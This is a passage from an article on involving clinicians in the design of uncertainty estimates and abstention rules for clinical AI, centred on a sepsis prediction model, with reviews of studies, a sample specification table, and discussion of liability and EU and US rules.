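| Test with users | Researchers, with clinicians who did not help design it | The test measures only the model | The team takes approval as proof of benefit |
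| Run silently beside care | Hospital managers, after doctors review the charts | Alerts arrive too late to matter | Unpaid reviewers check only a few easy cases |
| Train staff | Heads of department | Staff learn formulas instead of actions | Only volunteers attend |
| Monitor and recalibrate | A named doctor and data scientist, under the hospital's safety board | Nobody follows up withheld cases | The one interested doctor leaves |

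Developers can still choose the technical method, such as an ensemble or dropout, as long as the resulting uncertainty estimates support the actions the group has agreed on.

### Start from the decision

In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked five physicians and a nurse to describe a recent sepsis case and their experience with the sepsis module in Epic's hospital record software. All six ignored the module. One emergency doctor said that staff who relied on it would usually be three to four hours behind. Most did not know what to do after a high or low score. One thought that a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but that a simple prompt to think about sepsis would help.

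An interval around the score would have solved none of these problems. The clinicians wanted help earlier, while they were still considering diagnoses and choosing tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that plots a patient's sepsis risk up to four hours ahead, with a grey band showing the uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that should narrow the band most.

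SepsisLab calculates the uncertainty band by filling in the missing results with many plausible random values and measuring how much the predicted risk varies. For each missing test, it then tries 500 possible results and averages the uncertainty that would remain. A doctor can select lactate, for example, and see the expected band before ordering the test. On stored hospital records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the software selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

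The band reflects only the uncertainty from missing test results, so it could be narrow even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Also, the test that narrows it most may not be the one that changes the treatment.

The same six clinicians later tried SepsisLab on ten stored patient records. They liked it, and all six said they would use the test suggestions. But their earlier interviews had shaped the design, they had no other version to compare it with, and the researchers did not measure whether the clinicians' diagnoses improved. One physician promised to order whatever tests the model needed, which could mean more blood tests without better care.

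The choice of participants also affects what a team learns. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system for kidney disease and pregnancy care that the team developed with senior doctors over six years. In early interviews, clinicians rejected a single risk score because it left out how the patient's condition had changed over time. The team switched to a type of model that could show those changes, a switch that would have been much harder after launch.

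When 16 clinicians tested AICare, senior doctors searched the underlying data and challenged the software's reasoning. Junior doctors explored less and used the output to organise their own analysis. If a team consults only senior doctors, it may put the reason for a warning on a separate screen that junior doctors may not open.

### Decide what each kind of uncertainty should trigger

Once the group has named the decision, it can weigh the harm of each possible error. Members should write down their weights before discussing them, because a junior doctor may not want to contradict a consultant in a meeting. If the weights differ widely, developers can apply each set to past cases and show which patients would receive different care. That gives the group something more concrete to discuss than a ratio of harms.

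Each source of uncertainty then needs an action. CURE-AI, the conceptual framework that Zikos and colleagues published in November 2026, sets out rules for choosing one. Under these rules, the same 20% uncertainty could lead the software to request a missing blood test, make a low-risk recommendation or leave a decision about cancer surgery to a doctor.

The threshold for deferral could depend on the user as well as the hospital. An experienced specialist might receive an automated recommendation in a case that the software would hand back to a resident, a doctor in training. The resident, perhaps the only doctor on the ward at night, could then be left without a recommendation in the hardest cases. Night staff might prefer the software to refer such cases to a senior colleague.

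Another rule stops the software from suggesting further tests if the data are complete and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. But current methods cannot reliably identify aleatoric uncertainty in classification, and a scan or examination that the model doesn't use as input might still settle the diagnosis.

CURE-AI is a proposal that Zikos and colleagues illustrate with one invented patient with diabetes. They have not tested it on patient data or asked clinicians and other stakeholders to assess it. They suggest starting with a simulation on past records, followed by a usability study. They write that the framework's core premise would need revision if clinicians using CURE-AI do not order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than those using ordinary AI.

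### Test what people do with the display

Developers can easily choose the display without clinicians, even after interviewing them carefully. Zhang and colleagues gave SepsisLab a confidence band because earlier research had found that such bands inspire trust. They knew that other displays had led to more accurate judgements of risk, but reasoned that doctors would use the chart to compare risks rather than read exact values. Clinicians could have tested that assumption by working through cases with two or three rough versions of the chart.

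In a German study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) developed software that forecasts a ward's nursing needs and staff absences for the next 30 days. They describe one co-design session, with an experienced shift planner, which led them to group the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts. They then tested the software with 16 staff at one hospital (12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses).

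Participants saw the forecast alone, the forecast with a 95% prediction band, and the band with a record of the previous month's forecasts. In the table, a score of 1 means a participant picked exactly the right days.

| Display | Days that needed action | Days with least certain absences | Days with most certain nursing needs | Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 0.96 | Not asked | Not asked | 5.00 |
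| Forecast and band | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.94 |
| Forecast, band and past record | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4.44 |

Staff could see when a shift needed more or fewer people, but most could not tell which forecasts were uncertain. When asked for the most uncertain day, participants often chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. They made this mistake even after reading a note that explained the width. Adding the band to the forecast also made them less confident in their decisions.

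Even participants who broadly understood the uncertainty band asked what to do with it. One planner suggested keeping extra staff available on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend showing such actions on the screen, using worked examples, and replacing the band with something simpler, such as a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold.

The study was small, and the researchers made the bands by hand to suit the tasks. The display with the past record always came last, so practice could have affected its results. Still, a developer could have found the main misreading much earlier by drawing a band on paper and asking five planners to point to the least certain day.

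The study also shows why a team should not take approval as proof of benefit. The software suggested six changes to a shift plan, sometimes with reasons. Most participants who engaged with the reasons found them useful, but on average they accepted 4.5 suggestions when given reasons and 4.4 when not. Eye tracking showed that they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when given reasons, so they may have checked the suggestions less carefully. Similarly, clinicians using AICare reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than without it.

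Some teams ask clinicians for their opinions only after building the method. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses, who found one simple type of interval unclear and of limited clinical value. One nurse suggested that a calibrated version could help decide whether to order a urine test. If the project had begun with that decision, the team could have tested whether the intervals helped clinicians decide better when to order the test.

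The final user test should involve clinicians who had no part in the design and include cases in which the model is confidently wrong. Researchers should score the clinicians' decisions before asking for their opinions.

### Run the software silently, then train and monitor

In a silent run, the software makes predictions for current patients, but staff do not see the predictions. Engineers can check whether data arrive on time, how often the software withholds a score and how many alerts each nurse would receive. Emergency doctors would also want to know whether the alerts would come before they act. Suppose the software correctly flags 40 patients with sepsis in a month, but doctors had ordered antibiotics for 28 of them before the alert. Then only the other 12 alerts could have led to earlier treatment.

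If sepsis occurs in 33 of every 1,000 stays, as in the Boston study of the Epic model, a hospital needs about 3,000 stays to see 100 cases. Doctors who do not know the scores should review charts from flagged, unflagged and withheld cases, because the usual computer rules miss patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. The hospital should pay for the many hours this takes. The team also has to agree in advance what to do if the silent software flags a patient whom staff seem to have missed, because warning the ward would affect the comparison and not warning it could harm the patient.

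Training should use practice cases, since explanations alone do not reliably work. The shift planners misread the band despite the note, and in the abstention experiment, clinicians missed more treatments even after passing a test of understanding. Only one of the six clinicians in the SepsisLab interviews knew that Epic's module could show which factors contributed to a score. Staff need to practise what to do when the software withholds a prediction, and the hospital has to repeat the training as new doctors and nurses arrive.

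Each month after launch, the named doctor and data scientist should review calibration, alert numbers and waiting times for referred patients. They also need to follow up patients without a score, because ordinary accuracy figures exclude these patients. Those figures may also improve without the model predicting any better, if its alerts lead staff to test and treat more patients for infection.

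Recalibration can also change who receives care. Suppose the hospital finds that the model predicts twice the true risk for every patient, and halves the scores. A patient who scored 10% now scores 5% and falls below a 6% threshold for review. The correction may be right, but clinicians should see which patients it affects before it goes live.

### A one-page specification for the sepsis model

The group can record its decisions on one page, so that developers know what to build and the hospital knows what to check. This example uses the same invented emergency department, and its figures are illustrative.

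| Item | What the group has agreed |
|---|---|
| Decision | For an adult with possible infection: treat for sepsis, arrange a doctor's review or continue ordinary care |
| Users | Nurses and emergency doctors of all grades, day and night |
| Prediction | Chance that the patient has sepsis now, judged against doctors' chart reviews |
| Exclusions | Children, and patients already receiving treatment for sepsis |
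| Harms | Missed sepsis 10 units, needless treatment 1, review 0.4 |
| Actions | Below 6%, ordinary care; from 6 to 17%, review within 30 minutes; above 17%, a doctor decides on treatment at once |
| Usual display | "Of 100 patients with these results, 31 have sepsis", with the time of the last update |
| Interval crosses 6% or 17% | The screen names a test that could change the action; if there is none, a doctor reviews the patient |
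| Missing blood count | "Sepsis not assessed: blood count missing. Please consider sepsis." |
| Unfamiliar patient | "Sepsis not assessed: few similar patients in the training data." A senior doctor reviews the patient |
| Workload limit | The software refers at most 15% of patients |
| No response | After 30 minutes, the nurse in charge calls the senior doctor |
| Before launch | A silent run with at least 100 sepsis cases, and calibration plots by age, sex and ethnic group |
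| After launch | Monthly checks; the hospital pauses the software if the share of withheld scores doubles |
| Owners | A doctor and a data scientist with paid time each week; the safety board approves new thresholds |

The thresholds assume that reviewing doctors miss 20% of sepsis cases and needlessly treat 10% of patients without sepsis. The department would have to replace these figures with its own and check that it can keep the 30-minute promise. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics raises mortality by up to 1.8%, according to *Development of a machine learning–based sepsis prediction model for real-world clinical settings*, so referred patients cannot wait until the end of a shift. A department with one doctor at night may need to add staff or narrow the review band.

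### Objections to working this way

Collaboration is slow, even in projects set up for it. For *We'll have to see how it works* (July 2026), Henkin, Remfry and colleagues interviewed 13 members of three UK research consortia developing AI for people with several long-term conditions. The interviews took place in early 2023, when the projects were in their first year of full work. Each consortium employed 20 to 30 researchers, and senior staff often worked on the project part-time.

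Data scientists heard from clinicians mainly in large meetings, where there was little time to explain anything. Models could take so long to run that clinicians had to wait until another meeting for an answer to a question. One data scientist described colleagues who might present 15 variations of an analysis when clinicians wanted to know which one to use. Many members, including clinicians, had never developed AI before.

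An epidemiologist in one consortium complained that a measure of uncertainty "doesn't exist among AI people". Many such measures existed by 2023, so the remark suggests that the methods had not reached the people who needed them. Patients, meanwhile, wanted to know about quality of life, which the health records did not directly measure.

*Bridging perspectives*, a small Finnish study by Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026), found similar difficulties. Its interviews with four health professionals and five AI experts revealed misunderstandings between the groups and too little training, though three of the four health professionals replied only by email. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that university careers add to the problem, because quick papers about AI outperforming doctors bring more recognition than years of joint work.

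Clinicians and developers also judge models differently. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which developers looked for new patterns and treated the training data as the source of truth, while clinicians relied on established medical knowledge and the circumstances of the individual patient. More meetings may clarify these differences without resolving them.

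There is also little evidence that collaboration improves patients' health. The AICare test found no gain in accuracy, and the SepsisLab evaluation did not measure it. Neither study compared a system designed with clinicians to one designed without them, so neither can show what the collaboration added.

Even so, consulting clinicians can take little time. The first six SepsisLab interviews lasted about 35 minutes each, three and a half hours in total, and revealed that all six clinicians ignored a product their hospital had adopted. Larger projects need a budget. Henkin and colleagues want funders to pay for coordination between disciplines and for help turning technical results into accessible material. The same budget should cover clinicians' time.

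If clinicians disagree about a threshold, leaving them out means that the developer chooses for them and the disagreement remains. An intensive care unit and a general ward may have good reasons to use different thresholds, but within one department, someone has to make the final choice and record the objections.

Many clinicians are new to uncertainty quantification, so early meetings should focus on decisions, which they know well. Designers can then use prototypes to test whether clinicians understand a particular display.

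The lack of evidence that collaborating with clinicians improves patients' health is a harder objection to answer, though it counts more against a six-year project than against six interviews. Developers who work alone have no better evidence for their choices, but that does not prove that collaboration helps. A trial could test this by giving some departments the developer's standard version and others a version designed with clinicians, using the same model in both. Researchers would then compare missed sepsis, unnecessary antibiotics and staff time.

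### Who answers for a case that goes wrong

Clinicians have a personal interest in these choices because they may be blamed for errors. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument that clinicians become "liability sinks" when they must answer for mistakes in software they cannot examine. Uncertainty flags could make this worse. If the software flags a third of all patients, its manufacturer can point to a warning in many of the cases that go wrong, even if no doctor could have responded to every flag. The workload limit in the specification helps prevent this.

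An investigation should look beyond the last person who saw the patient.

| What happened to a patient with sepsis | What to examine first |
|---|---|
| The software withheld the score and the screen stayed blank | Why the manufacturer and hospital accepted a silent result |
| A message appeared, but no doctor was free for three hours | Staffing and the number of referrals |
| A doctor saw the message and did not examine the patient | The doctor's reasons, training and workload |
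| The software gave a 2% risk and no warning | Whether the model was still calibrated for such patients |

The last case may involve no mistake, because about 2 in 100 patients with a correctly calibrated 2% risk do have sepsis. If the monthly checks had shown that low scores were unreliable, the hospital would have to explain why it kept using them. To settle such questions, the hospital needs a record of what the model calculated, what appeared on each user's screen and which thresholds were in force.

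Zikos and colleagues would make the hospital's governance board accountable for keeping CURE-AI's rules up to date. The board should also be accountable for thresholds set on clinicians' advice, because few clinicians will volunteer to advise if they fear personal liability whenever a threshold turns out to be wrong for a patient.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also affects manufacturers. It lets people injured by a defective product, including software, claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

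### What the rules require

As of late 2026, the main rules and reporting guidelines contain little about the uncertainty of individual predictions. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that about 96.7% of AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route based on similarity to an existing device. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance from January 2025 includes uncertainty quantification in its plans for monitoring devices after launch. But FDA guidance is not legally binding. The article lists the Epic Sepsis Model as exempt from review before sale, so a hospital cannot assume that a regulator has checked the software it buys.

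In the EU, most medical AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 13 requires instructions that cover accuracy, limits of performance, known risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups of people. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* interprets this to mean that manufacturers should use uncertainty quantification to communicate the limits of performance. The article does not use the word "uncertainty", so a manufacturer might try to comply with average figures alone.

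These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies that develop or test prediction models, requires confidence intervals for measures of performance such as the AUROC. A study can meet that requirement without giving an interval for any individual patient's risk.

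DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for reporting early studies of decision support in live care. It covers how users saw the output, what errors occurred and how the researchers studied human factors. Researchers can describe an uncertainty display or an abstention message under these headings, but the guideline does not require the software to have either.

A hospital could use its purchase contract to require an uncertainty estimate for each patient, test results from its own wards, access to records of withheld predictions and the right to change the thresholds.
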